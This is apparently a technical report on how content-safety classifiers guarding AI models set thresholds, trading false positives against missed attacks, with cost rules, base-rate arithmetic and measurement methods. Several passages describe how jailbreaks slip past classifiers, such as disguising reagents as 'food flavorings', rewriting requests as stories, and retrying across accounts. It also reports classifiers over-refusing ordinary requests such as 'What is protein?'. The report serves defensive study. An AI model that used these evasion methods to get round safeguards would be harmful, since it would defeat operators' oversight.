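# False positives and threshold setting in content-safety classifiers

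## What a safety classifier does and what its threshold decides

A content-safety classifier is an automated system that reads the requests going into an AI model, the replies coming out, or both, and scores each one for how likely it is to be harmful. It is separate from the model it guards. Whoever runs the system picks a threshold, and the classifier acts on anything that scores at or above it. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also more people who meant no harm, and raising it does the reverse.

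AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They add classifiers because jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, can defeat that training. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts on a 2024 version of its Claude model. Without a classifier, 86% of the prompts worked, compared with 4.4% when classifiers were added. Synthetic prompts are a poor guide to what a determined person can do, but the size of the drop shows why companies use classifiers as well as training.

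### One request, step by step

Google's developer documentation, *Safety and content filters*, contains an example that covers nearly the whole sequence. A developer instructs Gemini 2.5 Flash to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark.

Google first screens prompts for a short list of prohibited material, chiefly child sexual abuse material, and this prompt passes. The model then writes its reply, and a filter scores the reply from 0 to 1 for four kinds of harm. In the sample output, hate speech, dangerous content and sexual content all score practically zero, while harassment scores 0.72. Google sorts the scores into four bands (negligible, low, medium and high), and 0.72 is in the medium band. The developer has set the harassment filter to block anything in the low band or above, so the filter deletes the reply,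 and the developer's program receives an empty result with "safety" as the stated reason.

If the developer had chosen the setting that blocks only the high band, the same insults to the universe would have gone through, with no change to the model, the filter or the reply.

Other companies arrange the checks differently. The research paper behind Anthropic's announcement, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), described one classifier for the request and a second that read the reply as the model produced it. Attackers exploited this separation. For instance, they got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which left little to flag for a classifier that saw only the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the request checker with an "exchange classifier". It scores the request alone, then scores the reply in batches as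 the model writes, using the request as context for phrases like "food flavorings".

Running a large classifier over every exchange takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues put one that needs less compute in front. This first classifier reads all the traffic and passes about 10% of it to a more accurate one, which alone can block. A wrong flag at the first stage doesn't affect the user, so the first threshold can be very strict. A guarded system may therefore have several thresholds, and a question about "the threshold" needs to specify which. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can be checked too. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, grades their verdicts on the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer separately.

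Classifiers also differ in what their scores measure. On the ordinary Gemini developer service, the filters rate the probability that content is unsafe, without accounting for its severity. Google's *Safety settings* notes that "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", though many readers would call the second more severe. Google's enterprise platform combines probability and severity by default. Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio* describes sliders that work on severity, with separate settings for requests and replies. A threshold works the same way in each case, and from here on "score" means likelihood of harm.

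Last comes the action, and there are several besides blocking:

- The application can show the reply with a warning.
- It can record the score and do nothing else. Google's enterprise platform has a restricted setting that returns scores without blocking.
- It can send the item to a human reviewer, or act against an account that keeps submitting flagged material. OpenAI's *Moderation* suggests both.
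- It can fall back, which means handing the flagged request to a less capable model, as Anthropic did when it launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

The harm from a wrong flag depends on what the system does in response. A slightly weaker answer is a nuisance, but an empty page in the middle of a job can set someone back an afternoon.

### Classifier block, model refusal, written policy

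Chatbot refusals look alike to the user. Google observes in its guidance on safeguards that most popular chatbots show a canned apology in place of a blocked reply. That apology reads much like a model declining in its own words. A refusal may have any of three different causes.

A classifier block means that the classifier, which is separate from the model it guards, scored the request or reply at or above the threshold. The operator can change that outcome by moving the threshold or retraining the classifier, without changing the model. A model refusal comes from the model's own training and has no threshold to adjust. The classifier and the model both imperfectly carry out a written policy in which the company decides which topics are out of bounds.

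Even developers can struggle to tell classifier blocks from model refusals. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that the two are distinct but both reach the developer's program under the same label, "refusal". A second field names the kind of classifier that fired, such as cybersecurity or biology, but it can be empty, according to Anthropic's current developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*. The guide also lists a category for requests that could help to build competing AI models, which Anthropic restricts under its commercial terms, so a policy can serve purposes other than preventing harm.

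The distinction matters because each cause has a different remedy. Suppose a penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems, asks Fable 5 for a working exploit and is blocked. Anthropic lists exploit development among the things it expects the classifiers to block, while acknowledging that it is part of security professionals' daily work. A more accurate classifier would only enforce that rule more reliably. Debugging, however, is on Anthropic's benign list, so if a programmer's request for debugging help is blocked, the cause is either an error or what the company calls its safety margin. This margin consists of requests that are probably benign but that Anthropic blocks on purpose to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that users experience the margin as the model refusing reasonable requests.

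This also makes "false positive" ambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses the term both for a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope and for the ordinary biology questions that Anthropic chose to block when it launched the model. This report uses the wider sense because it better fits the user's experience. A false positive is a legitimate request or reply that the classifier flags, whether by accident or by design. The penetration tester's request is therefore also a false positive, but adjusting the threshold isn't meant to fix it. That takes a change of policy or a way to check who the tester is. When either the classifier or the model declines a legitimate request, it is usually called over-refusal.

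### The two errors and their rates

The opposite error is a miss, or false negative, in which the classifier lets through a harmful request or reply. To see how the two errors relate, suppose a system receives 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful and 9,990 legitimate, and its operator compares two thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
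| Legitimate requests flagged | 100 of 9,990 | 10 of 9,990 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 30% |
| False-positive rate | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Flag rate | 1.09% | 0.17% |
| Precision | 8% | 41% |

The rates have different denominators, which causes most of the confusion about them. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that the classifier flags. At the 0.5 threshold, it is 100 out of 9,990. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that get through, 1 out of 10. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, 109 out of 10,000. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, 9 out of 109.

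At a false-positive rate of 1%, about eleven of every twelve flagged requests in this example are legitimate. This is because the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, is only 0.1%. Legitimate requests outnumber attacks by 999 to 1, so even 1% of them is far more than the total number of attacks. If 100 of the 10,000 requests were attacks, and both error rates at the 0.5 threshold stayed the same, the classifier would catch 90 attacks and flag about 99 legitimate requests. Precision would rise from 8% to roughly 48%, even though the classifier had not improved. Precision depends on the traffic as well as the classifier, so a figure from one service does not apply to another.

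The flag rate needs care for a different reason, which is that it does not measure misses. A classifier that flagged nothing would have a flag rate of zero and would miss every harmful request. The flag rate is still the easiest number to collect on live traffic, because nobody has to decide which requests were harmful. A low rate also limits how many legitimate users the system can affect, since the flags include every false positive. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on real traffic in shadow deployment, meaning that it recorded its decisions without acting on them, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic.

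A trigger rate can also mislead readers who overlook its unit. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so that figure can't be compared with a share of requests.

### The curve of operating points

Each threshold gives a classifier a pair of error rates, called its operating point. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 gives 1.0% false positives and 10% misses, and a threshold of 0.8 gives 0.1% false positives and 30% misses. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of harmful items caught against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. At one end of the curve, the threshold is zero and the classifier flags everything, harmful or not. At the other end, the threshold is higher than any score the classifier gives, so nothing is flagged.

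Between those ends, changing the threshold moves the operating point along the curve. Raising the threshold can only remove items from the flagged set, so false positives fall or stay the same, while misses rise or stay the same. Reducing one kind of error therefore risks increasing the other. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 lets through 90 more legitimate requests and 2 more attacks, or 45 legitimate requests for each additional miss. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the harm an attack could do, which the curve doesn't show.

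A higher threshold makes a classifier less strict because it blocks less content. Product menus can easily suggest the reverse. Google's strictest setting, which blocks content with a low, medium or high score, has "low" in its name. The word "conservative" is more confusing still, because sources use it in opposite senses. Bricken and colleagues call Fable 5's safeguards conservative because they block a lot, while *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), a paper on a detector for models that handle both images and text, calls its detector more conservative when a higher threshold makes it block less.

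That paper's detector can move to a new operating point without retraining, but loosening the threshold affected some attacks more than others. Most of the unsafe combinations of material stayed easy to separate from benign requests across a range of thresholds, while one kind overlapped with benign requests much more. With a looser threshold, the detector misses the hard cases first, and neither a smooth curve nor a single average miss rate shows which attacks those are.

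A better classifier moves the whole curve. If a retrained version of the example's classifier caught 9 attacks while flagging only 10 legitimate requests, it would beat both settings of the old one. Demonstrating such a gain requires holding one error rate steady and comparing the other, which is roughly what Cunningham and colleagues did. They set the thresholds of their older two-part system and of the new exchange classifier so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot exchanges. People attacking the systems then found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older one and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate. Two is a small number to draw conclusions from, and the systems guarded different Claude models, though the researchers doubt that the difference in models mattered much.

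A fall in false positives does not by itself show that a classifier has improved. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in testing. It also checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content (dual-use work could serve either good or harmful ends). Retraining can improve the tradeoff between false positives and misses, but simply loosening the classifier also reduces fallbacks. Only a comparison of the miss rate before and after can distinguish the two.

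Whoever sets the threshold hears much more about false positives than about false negatives. The day after Fable 5's launch, a writer asked it "What is protein?" and the question alone triggered a downgrade to a weaker model. Understanding AI published the anecdote within days in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, and by then the same question got a normal answer. In a public trial of Anthropic's classifiers in February 2025, four participants extracted detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. Anthropic knew about it because the trial was a contest, with an automated grader and prize money. Outside a contest, attackers who get through have every reason to keep quiet, and unless somebody reviews the logs, their conversations look like any others that scored below the threshold.

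## Choosing the threshold: costs, rare attacks and attackers who try again

Choosing a threshold means deciding how many legitimate requests it is worth blocking to stop one attack. An operator who can estimate that number can calculate most of what else is needed to set the threshold.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking is a mistake only when the request is legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting the request through is a mistake only when it is harmful, so the expected cost of that is p × C_FN. Blocking is at least as cheap when

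(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false positive, the cut-off is 0.1%, and the operator should block a request even if it is 99.8% likely to be innocent.

Banks reason the same way when they refuse a large card payment that is probably genuine. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the rule and uses this example. In Elkan's figures, refusing a genuine payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole sum, and approving a genuine one earns 2% of it. With those numbers, the cut-off falls as more money is at stake. The bank should refuse a $100 payment once the chance of fraud reaches about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it reaches about 4%.

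Many classifiers ship with a threshold of 0.5. Elkan points out that standard training methods maximize accuracy, which implicitly sets the threshold at 0.5 and so treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, found that two of the three guard models it examined had their highest F1 scores at a threshold of around 0.1. F1 combines precision with the share of harmful items caught, but it does not factor in how bad each type of error is.

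### Scores that are not probabilities, and misses without a price

The rule needs a probability, and a classifier's score can serve as one only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 70% of the requests it scores at 0.7 are harmful. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a developer can set the threshold directly from the costs if the model is calibrated and the data are representative.

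Guard models have tended to be poorly calibrated. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them on 12 datasets, measuring the average gap between how confident a model was and how often it was right. The lowest average gap for any model was 14.4 percentage points on prompts and 11.4 on replies. Llama-Guard's gap ranged from 9 points on one set of prompts to 68 on another. WildGuard classified a set of jailbreak prompts well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its confidence was off by 35 points. These models are now old, but the results show that a model can classify well and still give inaccurate probabilities. Errors of that size are too large for a cut-off of 0.1% to be reliable.

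The make-up of the training data adds a second distortion. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and legitimate requests, and a live request scores 0.9. In the training data, that score meant odds of 9 to 1 that the request was harmful. If only 10 in a million live requests are harmful, Elkan's correction for the changed base rate turns those odds into 9 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.009%. A request would need a score of about 0.99 to reach a probability of 0.1%, so a cut-off that sounds strict can still flag requests that are very unlikely to be harmful. The correction also assumes that live attacks look like the ones in the training data, and attackers try to make theirs look different.

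Elkan notes that a classifier with badly wrong probabilities may still rank items in roughly the right order, in which case an operator can find the threshold by trying several on labelled examples. To compare the results, the operator still has to decide how bad each error is.

Nobody has a good estimate of the average cost of a miss when the harm is catastrophic, because there is no run of past cases to average. Someone who extracts help with a biological weapon may lack the skill to use it, might have found the same facts in a library, or might go on to kill a great many people. Defensible guesses about how often a miss leads to a pandemic can differ by a factor of a thousand, and the cut-off changes with them. Suppose a false positive costs $1 and an engineered pandemic costs $1 trillion. If one miss in a billion leads to a pandemic, a miss costs $1,000 on average and the cut-off is about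 0.1%. If one in a million does, a miss costs $1 million on average and the cut-off is 0.0001%. With 10 harmful requests per million, that is below the base rate, so the rule would block even a request about which the classifier had learned nothing, and in practice the operator would have to shut down the service.

### A budget for false positives

*Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, also describes the Neyman-Pearson approach, an alternative to the cost rule that doesn't require assigning costs to errors. Originally developed for hypothesis tests, it limits the rate of one error and makes the other as small as possible within that limit. For a safety classifier, that usually means choosing a maximum false-positive rate, say 0.1%, and then using the strictest threshold that stays within it. Cunningham and colleagues compared two systems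 in this way, with each refusing 0.1% of a public set of conversations.

A threshold that meets the false-positive limit on a sample can still break it on the whole population. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, generated 1,000 artificial datasets and, on each, set the threshold so that the sample just met a 5% limit. About half of the resulting classifiers broke the limit on the population. Tong, Feng and Li recommend setting aside some legitimate items, ranking their scores, and placing the threshold high enough in the ranking that the chance of breaking the limit is small, such as 5%. By their formula, keeping that chance to 5% with a 0.1% limit takes at least 2,995 legitimate requests, and with that few the threshold has to be the highest score among them.

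The limit could instead apply to misses. In their cancer example, Tong and colleagues give priority to not telling a sick patient that she is healthy. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) includes a threshold of this kind for guard models, set at the lowest score of any known harmful example. This threshold is guaranteed to catch every attack already collected, but it could miss new ones.

*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) warns that when an operator limits one type of error, the other can grow large. It proposes leaving some cases undecided, which a safety system could pass to a slower classifier or a person. In an example from network security, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) evaluated systems for sorting intrusion alerts against a budget of 10 false positives a day. In one group of set-ups, a Gemini model kept false positives low by throwing out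 real attacks, and the share detected fell from 53% to between 30% and 41%. In another group, where the model saw more of the evidence on each attack, Gemini 4 cut false positives from 13.3 a day to 3.3 without losing any real attacks.

Setting a false-positive budget also involves a judgement about costs. Suppose a million requests include 10 attacks, and raising the budget from 0.05% to 0.1% would increase the share of attacks caught from 90% to 95%. This would block 500 more legitimate requests and stop, on average, half an attack more. An operator who stays at 0.05% is implicitly judging that a miss costs less than 1,000 false positives. If attacks became ten times as common, stopping each extra attack would mean blocking only 100 more legitimate requests, but a fixed budget would not adjust for the change. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) explain that costs and base rates affect the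 best threshold only through a single combined ratio, so ten times as many attacks has the same effect as misses that are ten times as costly.

False-positive budgets tend to be round numbers. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes the usual limit of 0.05 in statistics as a longstanding convention, and a budget of 0.1% is probably a convention too.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) built small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false positives in ordinary traffic and 5 on misses. When comparing classifiers, they also gave a weight of 2 to false positives on harmless security questions, because they wanted almost never to flag ordinary users but could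 accept an occasional wrong flag on a security question.

The weights apply to rates rather than individual errors, so one percentage point of false positives counts as much as ten percentage points of misses. In a million requests with 10 attacks, one percent of ordinary traffic is about 10,000 requests, and ten percent of the attacks is one attack. At that base rate, assumed here for illustration because theirs is not public, the weights treat one miss as equal to about 10,000 false positives. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of harmless security questions, and missed 8.6% of short attacks.

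Software can search for a threshold, but the result depends on the weight someone gives each outcome. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) put safeguards around a small open model and tried 48 settings: 16 combinations of safety instructions, each with the filter off, blocking at 0.5 or blocking at 0.8. An optimisation program then found settings about as good as the best of the 48 in roughly an eighth of the time. It minimised a score with hand-picked weights: 0.4 each for malware and jailbreak successes, and 0.1 each for delay and harmful-looking replies to benign prompts.

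Abdulkadir intended that last term as a stand-in for over-refusal, but it counted replies that the classifier judged harmful after filtering, so replacing a good answer with a canned refusal could improve the score. Nothing in the objective penalised needless blocking, so the search favoured the filter that blocked at 0.5, which is stricter than the one that blocked at 0.8, although the paper calls the first "mild" and the second "strict". The same classifier also served as both filter and judge, a weakness Abdulkadir acknowledges, and each benchmark had only 50 prompts. The speed-up is believable, but the settings the search found are not a guide for any product.

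### When attacks are rare

The table of 10,000 requests in the previous section had one attack per thousand. Precision falls much further when there is only one per 100,000. The example here is again a million requests with 10 attacks, and the classifier catches 95% of them.

| False-positive rate | Legitimate requests blocked | Attacks stopped | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
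| 0.05% | 500 | 9.5 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, catching all 10 attacks would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%, whereas halving the false positives would nearly double it.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of overlooking how rare the thing being tested for is. Axelsson applied it to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small network that produces a million log records and suffers two break-ins a day. A detector that caught both break-ins but also raised 100 false alarms a day would have a precision of about 2%. He concluded from this that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed intrusions do.

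His argument depends on the person who reads the alarms. He pictured one security officer with other duties, who would soon learn to ignore a system that was nearly always wrong. Computer security had no experiments on this, so he drew on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

Automatic blocking doesn't rely on a human reviewer who could be worn out by false alarms, so a precision of 0.9% does not by itself show that a threshold is wrong. At that precision, the system blocks about 105 legitimate requests for each attack it stops, which is better than having no classifier if a missed attack does more harm than 105 false positives. If a missed attack does as much harm as 999 false positives, blocking is justified for any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and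 the average blocked request is nine times as likely to be harmful as that cut-off requires.

High overall precision can also hide a threshold that is too strict. Moving the threshold slightly changes the outcome only for requests that score close to it, so the relevant figure is the share of harmful requests among those just above it. If that share is 0.02%, the threshold is too strict, given this weighting of false positives against missed attacks.

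The effect of false positives also depends on who the 1,000 wrongly flagged people are. Kramár and colleagues' probe flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests, so false positives fall more heavily on people whose work resembles an attack, and the same people run into them day after day. People would hardly notice the same number of false positives if they were spread evenly over a million requests.

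### Attackers who try again

All these sums treat each request as a separate event, whereas an attacker whose request fails can rephrase it. If every try has the same chance m of slipping through, and the tries are independent, then at least one of n tries succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − m)^n.

If a classifier misses 5% of attacks, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. If it misses 1%, the chance is 18%.

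Independence is a strong assumption, and an attacker's real chance of success may be higher or lower than it implies. An attacker who resends the same words to the same classifier will usually get the same score, so 20 tries count as one. Misses may also cluster by type. If the 5% of attacks that the classifier misses all use one technique, an attacker who knows it will succeed on the first try, while one who doesn't will fail however many times they try.

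Attackers can also learn from each refusal and improve their next try. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, gave efficient algorithms for reverse-engineering simple spam filters by gathering information about them. The choice of method can matter more than persistence. When Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite short cyberattack requests as stories, their probe's miss rate rose from 8.6% to 42%. A more complicated method that used feedback to refine its attempts did not do significantly better than a single rewrite. At a 42% miss rate, an attacker who makes five independent tries has about a 93% chance of getting at least one past the probe.

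However, getting past the classifier once isn't always enough. The model may still refuse, and some projects need many answers. An attacker who needs five separate pieces of help, with 20 tries at each and a 5% miss rate, has about an 11% chance of getting all five.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game in which the spammer alters a message only if getting it delivered is worth more than what the spammer loses by altering it. The simulated spammer had enough to gain to justify adding 20 words per message. An ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the spammer adapted and all 481 afterwards. Against the same spammer, a filter designed to anticipate these changes missed 93 and produced no false positives.

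That recovery relied on both sides knowing each other's costs and methods, which Lowd and Meek called unrealistic. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for more rounds, it never settled, because words that had helped the spammer in one round helped the classifier detect him in the next. The condition for attacking at all does carry over to AI systems. *Adversarial classification* (2018) describes fraudsters who learn that large transactions attract attention and replace one large transaction with many small ones, because small ones take little effort or money to make. The same is true of prompts, unless the operator raises the effort or money they require.

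Account bans limit how many times an attacker can try. If the operator closes an account at its third flagged request, an attacker with one account and a 5% miss rate succeeds with probability 14%, down from 64% with 20 tries. Someone who wants all 20 tries needs seven accounts, so the protection depends on how hard it is to get new accounts. A limit of five tries a day doesn't change the 64%, but it spreads the tries over four days, during which a reviewer might notice them.

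The base rate matters again when an operator bans accounts, because low precision means many wrongful bans, and losing an account is much worse than losing one reply. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly when hackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting before responding. Banning an account only after three flags is a simple version of the same idea, and it works well for ordinary users. Someone who sends 100 requests at a false-positive rate of 0.1% has roughly a 1 in 6,000 chance of collecting three wrong flags. But a security professional whose harmless questions trigger the classifier 6.7% of the time would have about a 97% chance of collecting three over the same number of requests. Both figures assume that flags are independent, which makes the rule look safer for ordinary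 users than it is. An operator who bans by counting flags will remove many legitimate experts unless somebody reviews the cases first.

### A threshold for each harm

Dalvi and colleagues considered one missed spam message insignificant but thought losing one genuine email could be disastrous. In their most lopsided experiment, they treated a false positive as 1,000 times as harmful as a miss, which means filtering a message only when it is at least 99.8% likely to be spam. The same formula gave a cut-off of 0.1% for the weapons classifier, because there a miss was treated as about 1,000 times as harmful as a false positive.

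Insults are closer to spam. An insult that gets through annoys a reader, who can close the window, about as much as a wrongly blocked reply annoys a novelist. The two errors do roughly equal harm, so the cut-off is somewhere around 50%. It also hardly matters if someone gets an insult on the twentieth attempt.

The threshold for self-harm is harder to choose. A miss may contribute to a death, which is a reason to set the threshold low, but a false positive can also be serious if someone looking for help is refused. The best threshold probably depends on the action the system takes. Showing a helpline number beside the reply does little damage when it is wrong, so C_FP is small and the system can do it at a low score. Refusing to talk does more damage when it is wrong, so it should require a higher score. One classifier can support both actions with two thresholds.

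Biological weapons favor a lower threshold because the damage may be irreversible, a determined attacker will try again, and most false positives take up only some of a student's or researcher's time. Anthropic made this kind of choice when it set a safety margin on Fable 5. The harm from a missed attack can only be guessed, so the threshold is a policy choice that calculation can't settle. Operators who state their guess at least allow others to dispute it.

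A single threshold can't suit every kind of harm. A threshold of 0.1% would block any message with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an insult. If the threshold were 50%, the system would answer a question that had a 49% chance of coming from someone building a biological weapon.

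## Measuring both kinds of error

After choosing a threshold, an operator still has to measure the error rates it produces. This requires a set of requests known to be legitimate, to measure false positives, and a set known to be harmful, to measure misses. Live traffic is unlabeled, so someone has to decide which requests belong in each set, and those decisions can change the measured error rates as much as switching classifiers would.

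### Benign test sets

The simplest way to estimate a false-positive rate is to run the classifier on requests designed to be legitimate and measure the share it flags. Over-refusal benchmarks do this with requests that only look dangerous. The first of them, XSTest, consists of 250 hand-written safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026, *RefusalBench*). Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, illustrates XSTest with a question about how to kill a Python process. OR-Bench later extended the approach to 80,000 prompts.

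These prompts are deliberately hard, so a classifier's error rate on them is not its error rate on ordinary users' prompts. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, ran two open guard models on 100 prompts from OR-Bench's hard set and 100 ordinary ones. Their figures imply that WildGuard blocked 78 of the hard prompts and 13 of the ordinary ones, while Llama Guard 3 blocked 10 of the hard prompts and 1 of the ordinary ones. Reports of WildGuard's false-positive rate therefore need to identify the prompts used.

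Small benchmarks also can't measure the low false positive rates that large services need. A classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of prompts like the 250 safe ones in XSTest would have a 78% chance of flagging none of them. Even a perfect score shows only that the rate is below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence.

A test set of ordinary prompts can miss false positives that are concentrated in one style of writing. Karne retrained an open guard model, Qwen3Guard, on harmful requests in three wordings, from indirect to blunt, and then reset its threshold to flag 1% of a pool of ordinary chat prompts. The retrained guard had a false-positive rate of 0.7% on other ordinary prompts, but 16.1% on harmless prompts that Karne had reworded to be less direct. Indirect wording had appeared only in harmful requests during training, so the guard had learned to associate it with harm. Adding indirect harmless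 prompts to the training data lowered the 16.1% rate to 1.1%.

Developers can also train on a benchmark's prompts, but Karne found that doing so made a guard miss more harmful requests. The version with the 1.1% rate still flagged 9.4% of XSTest. Adding 1,350 safe prompts from OR-Bench to its training data lowered that figure only to 8.3%, while the average share of harmful requests it caught across 24 other benchmarks fell from 55% to 44%. Karne's explanation is that OR-Bench's safe prompts are written in the same roundabout way as many persuasive attacks, so the guard learned to treat that style as safe. Readers can learn little from a better over-refusal score unless the developer also reports how many harmful requests the guard misses.

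### Estimating the rate from live traffic

An operator who wants the false-positive rate for its own users has to sample their conversations. The flag rate is free, but it mixes wrong flags with right ones. Converting it requires the precision and the base rate as well:

false-positive rate = flag rate × (1 − precision) / (1 − base rate)

In the first section's example, the classifier flagged 1.09% of traffic with a precision of 8%, which gives a false-positive rate of 1.0%. The flag rate and the false-positive rate are close there because harmful requests are so rare that nearly every flag is wrong. If harmful requests rose from 0.1% to 1% of traffic and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, the flag rate would climb to 1.89%, but legitimate users would be no more likely to be flagged. An operator who mistook the flag rate for the false-positive rate might loosen the threshold in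 the middle of an attack.

Anthropic first published figures on real conversations in early 2025, for an early version of its classifiers. A prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to break it, but it refused too many harmless questions to be practical. The next version cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase Anthropic reported as not statistically significant.

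The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers than without them, which is 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. The announcement doesn't say whether anyone checked which of the 19 were mistakes, but this probably matters little. If 0.1% of the conversations were harmful, the sample held about five harmful ones, so at least 14 of the extra refusals affected legitimate users.

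More importantly, the lack of statistical significance doesn't mean that the classifiers had no effect. Suppose the unguarded model refused 2% of conversations and the two rates came from separate samples of 5,000. The data would then be consistent with anything from a fall of 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 0.95. On a service with a million conversations a day, a rise of 0.95 points would mean 9,500 more refusals.

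A sample of 5,000 conversations is far too small to measure the rates that operators now aim for. Anthropic's later system, Constitutional Classifiers++, flagged 0.05% of live traffic. At a true rate of 0.05%, 5,000 conversations yield 2.5 flags on average and none 8% of the time. An operator would need about 770,000 conversations to estimate that rate to within a tenth of its value.

Shadow deployment can supply samples of that size, and it shows the operator the flag rate on real users before the classifier blocks any of their requests. But the flags still come without labels, and users don't react to them. A user whose request is blocked may rephrase it, give up or cancel a subscription, and an attacker will try something else. Shadow traffic also excludes people who have already left. If biologists abandoned a service because its previous classifier kept refusing them, a test of the next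 classifier will include few biologists and make that classifier look better than it should.

Someone has to read the requests to label them. The flagged requests are a sensible place to start, because there are few of them and labeling them gives the precision. Misses are harder to count because they are scattered among the many requests below the threshold. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 unflagged requests that include one real miss, and they wrongly label 1% of the legitimate requests harmful. They will report about 100 misses, so the estimated miss rate will mostly reflect reviewer error.

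Many researchers now use AI models for labelling, which is cheap but can introduce a consistent bias. Karne used one to judge whether replies had helped with a harmful request, and asked two people to check 300 of its verdicts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two people scored 0.95 with each other but about 0.6 with the judge. In most of the disagreements, the judge labelled a reply evasive and the people labelled it helpful, so the judge undercounted harmful answers. In Anthropic's public trial of 2025, the automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on one of the eight questions. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of the outcomes. An error of that size is harmless in a contest, but it is five times the 0.05% rate that an operator might be trying to measure.

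Appeals also provide labels, since each successful appeal is a confirmed false positive. A blocked user asks for a second decision, often explaining what the request was for. The total number of false positives remains unknown, however, because most people blocked on a passing question will probably rephrase it or leave. If 2% of wrongly blocked users appealed, 20 successful appeals would represent 1,000 false positives, but the operator can't measure that share directly. Appeals may also rise only because the operator has made the form easier to find. They provide no data on misses, because users don't appeal when they get an answer.

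### Requests, sessions and agents

A rate also depends on what the operator counts. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of legitimate requests, and each flag is independent of the others. The chance that a session of 100 requests contains at least one wrong flag is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^100 ≈ 4.9%.

The figures are hypothetical, but both percentages describe the same classifier and the same users. Quoting the request rate instead of the session rate can make the system sound a hundred times less restrictive. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, would be consistent with a request rate of about 0.05% if each session had 100 independent requests, or nearly 5% if each had only one.

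In practice, false positives cluster within sessions, because a person who asks about viruses tends to keep asking about viruses. At a given per-request false-positive rate, clustering means that fewer sessions contain a false positive, but those sessions contain several. An operator therefore can't calculate the per-session rate from the per-request rate and has to measure both.

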